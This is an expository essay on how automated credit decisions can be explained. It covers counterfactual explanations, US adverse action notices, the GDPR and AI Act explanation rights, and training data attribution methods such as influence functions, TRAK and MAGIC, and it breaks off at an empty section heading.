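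Wachter and colleagues tested several distances on data about law students. They trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict first-year grades from race, previous grade average and entrance exam score. Then they searched for the changes that would give each of five students an average predicted grade. When they measured distance by plain squared differences, the search produced fractional and negative values for race. When they forced race to be either 0 or 1, it produced a previous grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. With the distance above and the same restriction on race, the search left all five grade averages unchanged and produced only sensible exam scores, and it changed the race of the two black students.

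The change of race is evidence that the network's prediction for those two students depended on their race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the ways the decision depends on the inputs. The white students' counterfactuals came from the same network and never mentioned race. Likewise, a lender could truthfully write to the applicant that she would have got the loan if she had not missed payments, without disclosing that her short history also mattered.

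A decision usually has more than one valid counterfactual. The search can reach different answers from different starting points, and changing the distance measure can change which one is nearest. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several diverse explanations. The smallest change may involve a correct fact that the person cannot alter, while a slightly larger change may be one she could make.

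Researchers who try to fool image classifiers use nearly the same search. They look for the smallest change to a picture that alters its label, and they often find one that people can barely see. The altered picture is close to the original but not quite one that a camera would take. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the hypothetical case must be possible as well as close, and that counterfactuals will not be reliable explanations for such data until researchers can describe what a realistic case looks like.

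### From a changed feature to a changed life

A counterfactual changes some inputs and holds the others fixed, which people can rarely do. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) illustrates the problem with income and length of employment.

Suppose another lender adds an applicant's income in thousands of dollars to twice her years in her current job, and approves anyone who reaches 50. An applicant who earns $40,000 and has been in her job for three years gets 46. The lender can truthfully tell her that another $4,000 of income would have been enough, and may not mention that length of employment counts. If she then moves to a job that pays $44,000, her years in the job drop to zero and her total falls to 44. She would have reached 50 if she had stayed for another year and got a $2,000 raise.

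Wachter and colleagues admit that they treat the variables as independent. They defend this partly by pointing to errors in the data. If a clerk has mistyped someone's income, correcting it does not change her length of employment, so the simple counterfactual is right. They also think few organisations could accurately model how a person's circumstances affect one another and then explain the model to a lay audience. Their defence works well for a person who wants to check her file, but it does not help someone who wants to know what to do next.

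Barocas and colleagues raise several further objections:

- The distance depends on the lender's data. One lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the job, and another's $10,000, so the two could give the same person different advice. Neither figure reflects what the change would cost her in money, time or effort.
- The change may conflict with other things she needs. Someone who is about to move to a job with better health insurance won't turn it down in order to increase her length of employment.
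- Moving in the recommended direction may not help steadily. A model might favour people who have spent two to four years in a job over those who have stayed for five or more, so a person who overshoots the target may do worse.
- A lender also sets an interest rate. It could describe the changes that lead to an expensive loan without mentioning what would lead to a cheap one, and nothing stops it from picking the rate that earns it most.

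Lenders also retrain their models, for example after a recession or because borrowers have changed their behaviour in response to earlier explanations. A person might spend a year making the recommended change and still be refused by the new model. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues have suggested that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that a lender must grant the loan to anyone who makes the change. This would move the risk from the applicant to the lender, who might have to lend to people it now considers likely to default. I suspect lenders would respond by attaching an expiry date to the promise or recommending larger changes than necessary.

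Researchers who study recourse, a person's ability to get a better decision by changing things within her control, have tried to answer some of these objections. One approach excludes changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger. Another replaces the statistical distance with an estimate of how hard each change would be, based on expert knowledge or on what the person herself reports. Other researchers offer several varied counterfactuals, or an interactive tool in which people try out changes. Barocas and colleagues think that these methods help, but that a lender must still guess what a person can do, since the difficulty of a change differs from one person to the next and she may not be able to describe all her constraints in advance. A lender could guess better if it collected more data about her health, family and plans, but then she would have to give up privacy to get advice.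 Offering many options avoids this loss of privacy, but each added option reveals more of the model.

Excluding changes that a person cannot make can hide discrimination. If a model marks someone down for her race, a search limited to things she can change will find a counterfactual about income or debt. She may conclude that the refusal was within her control when she had grounds to challenge it. Finding out how to get a loan and checking for discrimination therefore require different searches, and a lender that searches only for changes the applicant can make has not shown her whether the model discriminated.

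### The American notice of principal reasons

American lenders have had to explain refusals since long before anyone proposed counterfactuals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, a lender that refuses credit, or makes certain unfavourable changes to existing credit, has to give the principal reasons. Regulation B sets out how the lender does this in an adverse action notice, which can either include the reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to them.

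The reasons are brief, such as "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" on a sample form. Lenders generally give no more than four, and the official interpretation of Regulation B does not require them to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. Barocas and colleagues point out that such a notice may omit both the size and the direction of the change that would have helped.

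The reasons a lender gives must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor", and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. Congress reasoned that lenders who have to explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate, and it also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short. The two aims can conflict, because the factor that weighed most heavily against an applicant may be one that she cannot change.

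The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, stated in a 2022 circular that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made with complex algorithms. In 2025 it withdrew this circular and a later one, along with much of its other guidance. The withdrawal did not affect the statute, the regulation or its official interpretation, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026). A final rule of April 2026 removed the "effects test", under which a practice can count as discriminatory because of its results, but kept the notification duty and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. A lender with a complex model therefore still has to give accurate reasons, although the Bureau has withdrawn the clearest official statement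 of that duty.

Duties to explain automated decisions begin in California and Colorado in 2027. Colorado limits enforcement of its duties, so they may be less useful to someone who wants to press a claim.

### How a bank turns scores into reasons

Regulation B does not prescribe a method for selecting the reasons. The official interpretation gives two examples, both written for simple scorecards. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Neither method is designed to find the smallest change that would have led to approval, and Barocas and colleagues are not sure that lenders use either of them.

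Researchers at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, proposed a method for identifying the principal reasons for a refusal when the lender uses a complex model, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the lender first groups related features, such as several measures of credit history, into factors it can name in a letter. It then chooses an approved applicant's profile as a reference and uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the refused applicant's score and the reference score among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the principal reasons.

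Whether such a notice is faithful to the model depends on what we take it to claim. Suppose the lender's letter to the applicant names only her missed payments. One common test, called comprehensiveness, measures how far the model's refusal score falls when the named features are removed. Her score falls from 70 to 30, and a large fall is good on this test, so the letter does well. Another test, called sufficiency, measures how far the score falls when only the named features are kept. Her score again falls from 70 to 30, but here a large fall is bad, so the letter does poorly. Both results are accurate. The letter is faithful if it claims that the refusal depended on the missed payments, but not if it claims that they were enough to cause it.

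Shanklin and colleagues argue that many disagreements between tests of faithfulness are of this kind. They break a test into the altered cases it uses, how it evaluates the model's response to each case, and how it combines the results. They rewrite eight published tests in these terms. In their view, no test is correct in general, and an auditor has to justify the choice of test by the purpose of the explanation and the rules that apply to it.

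For the Wells Fargo method, they work out which test it implicitly passes. Let *s* be the logarithm of the odds of default, *x* the refused applicant, and *N* a notice that names *k* of the *m* factors. Pick a group of factors *D*, replace the applicant's values for them with those of the approved reference, and call the result *x*∖*D*. The notice's faithfulness is then the correlation, over many such groups, between two quantities:

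*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*∖*D*) and |*N* ∩ *D*| / *k*

The first is how much the risk falls, and the second is the share of the named reasons that were in the group. A notice scores well if replacing more of its reasons goes with a larger fall in risk. The probability of picking a group *D* is proportional to

1 / [ C(*m*, |*D*|) × |*D*| × (*m* − |*D*|) ]

where C(*m*, |*D*|) is the number of groups of that size. Very small and very large groups therefore get more weight than middling ones. Among notices of the same length, the one with the highest score lists exactly the factors that have the largest Shapley values.

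The rules and purposes of the notice support some of these choices. The notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so Shanklin and colleagues think the reference should be tied to the standard for approval, and preferably close to the threshold. The Wells Fargo method allows this, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each input. Comparing an applicant with such a strong profile can highlight shortcomings that many successful borrowers share.

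The treatment of factors that act together is harder to justify. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the log-odds, but only when both are present. Falling behind on payments adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
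| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries, but correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the figure for her credit use were wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. If a model applies the same penalty for having either or both of two problems, an applicant with both gains nothing by correcting only one, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who uses Shapley values has to explain why dividing a joint effect among factors should determine which reasons the applicant is given. Regulation B doesn't resolve this question. Their finding concerns a proposed procedure, and they do not examine notices that the bank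 has sent.

The choice of reference can also change the leading reason when the model and the applicant stay the same. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her available revolving credit. Delinquency contributed most to the gap between her and a broad sample of people who had only just passed. When she was instead compared with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more like hers, and who used 27% of their credit on average, revolving credit use contributed most. Either reason could appear in an accurate notice, and an applicant who received one would not know about the other.

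The two lenders from the previous section could send her identical notices, since both can truthfully give missed payments and a short history as the principal reasons. She would not learn from either notice that fixing one problem is enough at the first lender but not at the second.

### The European right to an explanation

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, people can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets them obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

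Lawyers argued for years about whether these provisions amount to a right to an explanation. Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no legally binding right existed. In February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, took the opposite view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a dispute over a mobile phone contract.

A phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company claimed trade secrecy. It had told her only that it gave equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her, and the information it provided indicated that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in 2019, but the authority enforcing the ruling decided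 that the company had already done enough. A second court then had to decide what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

An expert appointed by that court drew up a demanding list of what the company should disclose, including the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

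The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The explanation's main purpose is to let the person contest the decision, which requires understanding the reasons for it.

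The Court also suggested, but did not require, something close to a counterfactual. According to the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it might be appropriate for a company to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law may not impose a general ban on access to trade secrets.

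In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines on explaining automated decisions. *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, summarises them. Under the draft, organisations should give everyone a general explanation, usually before the decision, that covers the categories of data and the overall weight of the factors. On request, they should add a personal explanation with the data they used, the weight of each factor in that decision, and intermediate results such as scores. For complex models, the authority suggests describing what changes in the data would have led to a different outcome, but it warns that this may not be enough alone. It also objects to vague wording, citing an Amsterdam court that found "may", "could" and "possibly" unclear.

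A lender that followed the draft would tell the applicant much more than an American notice does. But consultation on the draft closed on 26 May 2026, and no final version appears to have been published by early October. The authority fined Uber in August 2026, but the fine is under appeal, so it does not yet establish how strictly the courts will enforce companies' duties.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with the help of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The affected person can ask whoever used the system to explain its role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. The right depends on the system being classed as high-risk, so any postponement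 of the high-risk rules also affects it.

### Which duties the methods can meet

| Duty | What existing methods can supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Principal reasons (Regulation B) | An attribution against a stated reference | A justified way of choosing the reference and ranking joint effects |
| Logic of an automated decision (GDPR) | Counterfactuals, and attributions with their reference | The data used, the steps in the process, and a plain account of both |
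| Role of the system in the decision (AI Act, Article 86) | The reasons for the system's own output | A record of what the human decision-maker did with that output |

The American duty is the easiest to meet with software because it requires so little. An attribution can identify factors that the model used, and the lender only has to name them. But when several rankings are defensible, it is hard to know whether these factors are the *principal* reasons. A lender should therefore set its reference and its rule for joint effects in advance and record both, so that a regulator can check that it did not pick the most convenient ranking for each applicant.

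To satisfy the European duty, a lender could combine a counterfactual with a short description of the process. The applicant might be told: "We used your payment record and the length of your credit history. Together they put you above our limit. Neither would have done so alone." This explanation is true of the model in every case, and she could use it to contest the decision and to plan. For a model with hundreds of features, no summary this short would be complete. The lender could still give her several counterfactuals and confirm each by running the model. Each would then be certain for the exact change tested.

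The applicant would have to trust that the lender had run the right model on the right data. The Austrian customer received information that contradicted the actual assessment, and an explanation alone would not have revealed this. Someone has to compare the explanation with the stored inputs and the version of the model that made the decision. The applicant can check her own data, but a supervisory authority or court is better placed to check the rest.

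Article 86 requires more than methods for explaining models can deliver. Suppose a loan officer sees the score of 70, reads the file and refuses. An attribution or counterfactual can explain the score, but it can't show whether the officer would have refused at 55 or whether she barely looked at the score. Unless she wrote down her reasons at the time, the bank can offer only her recollection.

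## Which training examples shaped an output

If the refused applicant's score of 70 stems from a few hundred loans that went bad in one recession, she could fairly object that those borrowers defaulted because of the recession, not for reasons that apply to her. Neither a feature attribution nor a counterfactual would reveal this problem, because both start from the finished model. Training data attribution examines how the loans the model learned from influenced her score.

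### Leaving out one loan

The most direct way to measure the effect of a training example is to train the model with and without it and compare the outputs. The difference is the leave-one-out effect. A lender can do this for a small model that trains in minutes, but repeated retraining takes too much computation for a large language model, as *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) notes.

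Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Statisticians developed them, and Koh and Liang brought them to modern machine learning in 2017. A very small model shows how they work. It predicts the risk of default for one group of borrowers by averaging past outcomes, where 1 is a default and 0 is a repaid loan. If the outcomes are 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the prediction is 0.6. Removing one of the defaults lowers it to 0.5.

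To estimate this change without recomputing the average, treat the prediction θ as the result of training. Give each loan *i*, with outcome *yᵢ*, the loss ℓᵢ(θ) = ½(θ − *yᵢ*)². The value of θ that minimises the average loss is the mean. Now give loan *i* a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

(1/N) Σⱼ ℓⱼ(θ) + ε ℓᵢ(θ)

At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

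*H* (dθ/dε) + *gᵢ* = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −*H*⁻¹ *gᵢ*

Here *gᵢ* is the gradient of the loan's loss with respect to the model's weights. *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Removing the loan takes away a weight of 1/N, so ε = −1/N. If *f* is the output of interest and *q* is its gradient with respect to the weights, the estimate is

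*f*(θ without *i*) − *f*(θ) ≈ (1/N) *q*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *gᵢ*

The gradient *gᵢ* measures how sensitive the example's loss is to changes in the weights. The inverse Hessian converts this gradient into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions where the loss curves less, and *q* converts that into a change in the output.

The averaging model has one weight, which is also its output, so *q* and *H* are both 1. The gradient for a default is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. Dividing by five gives an estimated change of −0.08 and a prediction of 0.52, but the exact answer is 0.5. The estimated change is too small because it divides by all five loans, although only four remain after the removal. With a thousand loans, the error would be about 0.1% of the effect.

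Errors grow when several examples are removed at once, because influence functions add up their individual effects. For removing two defaults, the estimate is 0.44 and the correct value is 0.33. For removing all three, the estimate is 0.36, but the correct value is 0 because the two remaining borrowers both repaid. The applicant's complaint about the recession concerns hundreds of loans, so this error could matter to her.

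### Why the approximation weakens for deep networks

The derivation assumes that the loss is convex (roughly bowl-shaped) and that training has reached the bottom. Linear and logistic regression fit this description. A neural network's loss has many low points, and training often stops before it reaches one. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for these networks the formula approximates how the trained model would respond to a change in an example's weight, and should not be read as a direct prediction of what retraining without the example would do. A court that wants to know whether a model would have behaved differently without a certain document needs an estimate of what retraining without it would do.

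The Hessian is also far too large to compute. For a model with a billion weights, it has a billion rows and columns. Researchers replace it with approximations such as EK-FAC, which uses much smaller matrices for each layer of the network.

Two training runs on the same data can produce different models by chance if they start from different random weights or take the examples in a different order. No method can attribute that difference to the data. Most methods therefore predict how newly trained models would behave on average, as Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC*. But a person harmed by a model usually has a complaint about that specific model. For such cases, *MAGIC* proposes single-model attribution, which keeps the starting weights, the order of the data and every other setting fixed, so that only a change in the data can change the result. The developer must have recorded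 those settings for this to work.

### Tracing influence through training

TracIn is an alternative that avoids the Hessian. It uses checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save during training. At each checkpoint, it compares the gradient for the training example with the gradient for the output, then adds up the results across checkpoints. An example scores highly if it repeatedly moved the weights in a direction that made the output more likely. TracIn is easy to compute, but it ignores how later training steps might strengthen or erase an example's earlier effect.

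Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, try to turn the network into a problem that statisticians know how to solve. They approximate the network near its final weights by a linear function, in which each example's gradient takes the place of its input features. These gradients have as many entries as the model has weights, so they multiply them by a random matrix that shrinks them to a much shorter list of *k* numbers. The random projection approximately preserves the similarities between gradients. They then apply an established leave-one-out formula for logistic regression:

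τ(*z*) = φ(*z*)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ *Q*

In this formula, φ(*z*) is the shortened gradient for the output being explained, and Φ contains the shortened gradients for all the training examples. The inverse in the middle replaces the inverse Hessian. For each training example, *Q* holds one minus the probability the model gives to the correct answer, so an example the model gets right with near certainty scores close to zero. To reduce the effect of chance, TRAK averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data. It then shrinks all the scores and sets the smallest ones to zero.

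The projection can discard too much information. In one experiment in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), exact matches on the single most positive training example fell from 68% to 44% and then 26% as the projection shrank from *k* = 1,350 numbers to 900 and then 450. Identifying the most influential document therefore requires a larger *k* than producing a rough ranking.

A third family of methods unrolls the training run. Suppose the developer had left example *z* out of the update at step *s* and had otherwise repeated the run exactly. The final loss on a test case *v* would have changed by approximately

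η*ₛ* ∇ℓ(θ*_T*, *v*)ᵀ [ ∏ (*I* − η*ₜ* *Hₜ*) ] ∇ℓ(θ*ₛ*, *z*)

The last factor is the effect of *z* on the weights at step *s*, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The product over all later steps *t* accounts for how those steps changed that effect. The first gradient converts the effect that remains at the end of training, step *T*, into a change in the loss.

This formula assumes the simplest training procedure, in which each update follows the current gradient. Most large models use AdamW, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the step separately for each weight. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) finds that this mismatch causes the largest error of its kind and derives a version of the formula for AdamW. The remaining error comes mostly from treating each update as linear. It grows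 with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the example and the end of training, so these methods are least reliable for examples used early in training. Rounding and hardware effects add a smaller error that no formula can remove. Batch composition and the learning-rate schedule cause no difficulty if the developer has a training log to replay.

MAGIC, the method from Ilyas and Engstrom, computes exactly how fast the output changes as an example's weight varies slightly, which is the influence function. It steps backwards through the recorded training run and adds up how each example's weight affected the output through every update. To predict the effect of removing examples, MAGIC still assumes that this rate stays constant, so for the five loans it would give 0.52, the same as the formula above.

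MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights causes only a small change in this rate. Standard training routines often aren't smooth. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but the method then can't attribute anything to the data from those steps.

### Testing the predictions

People tend to accept a list of influential examples when the examples resemble the output, even if the list is wrong. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests whether an attribution method's scores predict the output after retraining on part of the data. The researcher draws random subsets of the training data, trains a model on each, and records the output of interest. The researcher then predicts the output for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the Spearman correlation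 between the predicted and actual outputs, which compares their rankings. An LDS of 1 means that the method ranks the subsets correctly, and an LDS of 0 is no better than guessing. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each containing half of the data, and trained five models on each to average out randomness in training.

A perfect LDS doesn't mean that the predicted numbers are correct. For the averaging model, suppose the researcher leaves out two of the five loans at a time:

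| Loans left out | Predicted risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Two defaults | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| One default, one repaid loan | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Two repaid loans | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The order is right, so the LDS is 1, but every prediction is wrong. This also happens in practice. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of TRAK and of EK-FAC influence functions to plot them on the same chart as the real losses. The LDS also averages over random subsets, whereas a complaint is usually about a particular set of documents that have something in common.

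Datamodels achieve the best LDS. This method trains models on many random subsets of the data and fits the scores directly to their outputs, which can take tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs. Park and colleagues report that TRAK is about as accurate in their tests and takes 100 to 1,000 times less computing time. In later tests by Ilyas and Engstrom, TRAK and EK-FAC did much worse, scoring below 0.4. In those tests, the methods had to predict the behaviour of one specific model, which is harder than predicting an average.

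Here are some of the reported correlations with retraining. For the first two rows, researchers removed random groups of examples. For the others, they removed one example from one update.

| Model and training | Newer method | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier, 1% of data removed | MAGIC: 0.96 | Earlier methods: 0.25 |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned, 1% of data removed | MAGIC: 0.97 | Earlier methods: no better than guessing |
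| GPT-2, low learning rate | AdamW version: 0.84 | Simple version: 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, low learning rate | AdamW version: 0.67 | Simple version: 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, higher learning rate | AdamW version: 0.28 | Simple version: 0.16 |

The two Llama rows use the same model and data, but attribution was fairly reliable at one learning rate and weak at the other. A developer therefore can't assume that a method validated on one training run will work on the next. MAGIC's accuracy also declined when Ilyas and Engstrom removed as much as 20% of the data.

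Explaining one output with MAGIC takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model. On the image classifier, this took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times longer. But their computation time hardly rises with the number of outputs, whereas MAGIC must be rerun for each one. MAGIC therefore suits a dispute about a single output of a small or fine-tuned model, but is a poor choice for a regulator with thousands of cases. The developer of a very large model is unlikely to use several training runs' worth of computation to explain one answer.

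In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later tested MAGIC in a different way, by removing single text sequences from a short GPT-2 training run and measuring the effect on 64 test sequences. MAGIC's predictions correlated at 0.833 with the real changes, and the AdamW method reached 0.845 in less time. Some of the same researchers developed the AdamW method, so an independent comparison would be useful. Still, MAGIC's correlation of 0.833 for single examples suggests that the near-perfect results for random groups do not carry over to every question about a training run.

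### What happened with language models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influence functions for language models with up to 52 billion weights. Influential texts had a more abstract connection to the output in larger models, but influence dropped almost to zero when a training text had the key phrases in the opposite order. Their work made influence functions a practical tool for studying language models, but retraining models of that size to check the influence scores is too expensive.

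Later experiments on smaller models did include retraining, with mixed results. Dai and colleagues trained language models with 67 million weights on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. They wanted to know which sentences help a model learn a grammatical rule without containing the construction in question. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they used influence functions to select the 60,000 most influential sentences of this kind, removed them and retrained the model. For every phenomenon and all five models they started from, accuracy on new test sentences fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The additional drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on that phenomenon and 0.3 points on the others.

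*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result from four open models with one to seven billion parameters. The researchers studied whether a model declines to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used influence functions to rank the examples used in fine-tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model how to respond. They then deleted the top or bottom 2.5% of examples, or doubled their weight, and repeated the fine-tuning. The effects were weak and unstable, and sometimes the behaviour moved in the opposite direction from the prediction. Changing the strength of the reweighting did not help.

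When Luo and colleagues instead rewrote the responses in the selected examples to decline to answer, the model declined more often. Rewriting them to encourage answering had the opposite effect, and both changes had a larger effect than rewriting randomly chosen examples. A developer could therefore use the influence scores to find examples to rewrite in order to change the model's behaviour, but a court can't conclude from this that the original examples caused that behaviour.

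A difference in training data between the two experiments might explain the results. Dai and colleagues trained small models from scratch, so the sentences they removed were drawn from the models' entire training data. Luo and colleagues changed only the fine-tuning data of models already trained on vast amounts of other text, and the behaviour may have come from that earlier text. If so, even a perfect attribution to the fine-tuning data would not identify its source.

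A training example can also score high because of the wrong property. If texts about a disease tend to be formal, they may score high for a formal answer about that disease only because of their style. *Under the Influence* (2026) objects that earlier studies of language model training did not check whether high-scoring examples had the property that mattered.

Different methods often select different examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned language models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, similarity in meaning as measured by a separate model, or shared words. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately on how to rank the training data, but those that used different kinds agreed little, and how much they agreed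 depended on the task. This pattern was stable across models, so it is unlikely to be random noise.

These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because shared words and gradients measure different things. A company can therefore run several and present the most convenient result. A forum should ask which methods the company tried, and preferably agree on one before anyone sees the scores.

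### Matching text

Some tools search the training data for text that resembles the output. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its open OLMo models, finds passages that match parts of a model's answer word for word. The search is fast enough for a user to run while reading the answer, even though the data contain trillions of tokens (words or parts of words).

A match between an output and a text in the training data proves that the model's developer had the text in that data, and anyone with the data can verify it. That may be enough for a publisher if the company has denied using its articles. But a match does not prove that this copy caused the output, because the model might have produced the same sentence from many other copies or from general patterns of the language. A model can also learn a fact or a habit from texts that share no phrase with its answer,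 so a search that finds no match does not rule out influence.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses the established distinction between contributive attribution, which concerns how training data shaped the model's behaviour, and corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support an output. According to the paper, the examples with the most influence on a factual answer do not always state the fact. Some instead teach the model about the people or things involved, or what kind of answer usually follows such a question.

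The grammar experiment tested the difference directly. Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 sentences chosen because they shared vocabulary with the test sentences, and this did less damage than removing the sentences that influence functions had selected. For the five phenomena with enough data, removing 60,000 sentences that contained the construction itself also did less damage. Readers who looked for sources with the same vocabulary or construction would therefore have picked sentences that mattered less.

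### Finding bad data

Attribution is most useful to a developer who can check the results. If a model makes a strange error, the developer can rank the training examples by their influence on the error and have a person inspect the first hundred. Some may be mislabeled, or an attacker may have planted them to corrupt the model. A false lead takes a few minutes to rule out.

The score alone does not identify a mistake. In the averaging model, all three defaults have the same influence even if a clerk entered one of them by accident, so someone still has to look at the loan file.

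*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) reports how well different methods find 66 toxic conversations in a pool of 10,000. Each method ranked the conversations by similarity or influence, measured against a set of known toxic examples. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if all 66 come first and about 0.007 for a random order.

| Method | Score | Time in seconds |
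|---|---|---|
| Shared words (BM25) | 0.29 | Not reported |
| Similar meaning | 0.54 | 126 |
| Influcoder | 0.65 | 126, plus 247 for setup |
| Plain gradient similarity | 0.63 | 1,373 |
| LESS (gradients adapted to the optimizer) | 0.66 | 4,801 |
| DataInf (approximate influence function) | 0.15 | 5,037 |

LESS was the most accurate, but Influcoder, a small model trained to imitate gradient rankings, came close in a fraction of the time. DataInf took the longest and did worse than counting shared words. Influcoder's accuracy drops considerably on kinds of data it wasn't trained on, which may well include an attacker's examples.

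### Tracing a harmful behaviour

It is harder to show that certain documents made a model harmful. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues, who used influence functions to trace toxic language in a model with 160 million weights. Dropping the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Dropping half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text.

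The researchers then found that several things distorted the document scores, including common words and odd tokens in harmless text. When they scored individual tokens instead, corrected for these effects and suppressed about 2% of the tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten. The harm came from fragments scattered over many documents. A list of the worst-scoring documents would have included a lot of text that did little harm, and a company that deleted those documents could have claimed to have removed the cause while most of the toxicity remained.

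The lender can measure the effect directly instead of estimating it, by removing the recession loans, retraining with the same settings, and reporting the applicant's new score. If training involves chance, it should train both versions several times and report the spread of scores. If her score falls to 45, below the limit of 50, the lender knows that the recession loans caused the refusal. It may still have been right to use them, since another recession may come and a model trained without data from one could underestimate the risk.

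### Paying contributors

*Under the Influence* lists credit and compensation for rights holders among the uses of data attribution. The idea is to pay authors or publishers according to how much their work contributed to a model's outputs.

Leave-one-out effects would be a poor basis for payment. If two newspapers print the same agency report, removing either copy hardly changes the model because the other remains. Both papers would be paid almost nothing, even though removing both copies might change the model a lot. Data Shapley applies the averaging idea behind SHAP to training examples, measuring what each example adds to many different subsets of the data. Some of those subsets lack the other copy, so the two papers would share the credit equally. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* describes Data Shapley as a theoretical guarantee of fair allocation.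 Computing the values directly requires far too many training runs for a language model, but a newer version approximates them within a single run.

Even with accurate values, the parties would have to negotiate which outputs contributors are paid for. A text can make one answer more likely and another less likely, so they would also have to decide whether a negative contribution should reduce a payment. Because methods based on different information agree so little, the choice of method could also shift money from one publisher to another. A payment scheme based on these methods would probably need fixed rules and an independent administrator, much like existing schemes for music royalties.

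Matlin and colleagues state that measuring a work's contribution to an output "never confers permission to train on contested data". A company that pays a publisher a small share because the publisher's articles had little influence may still have had no right to use them.

### Who can run these methods

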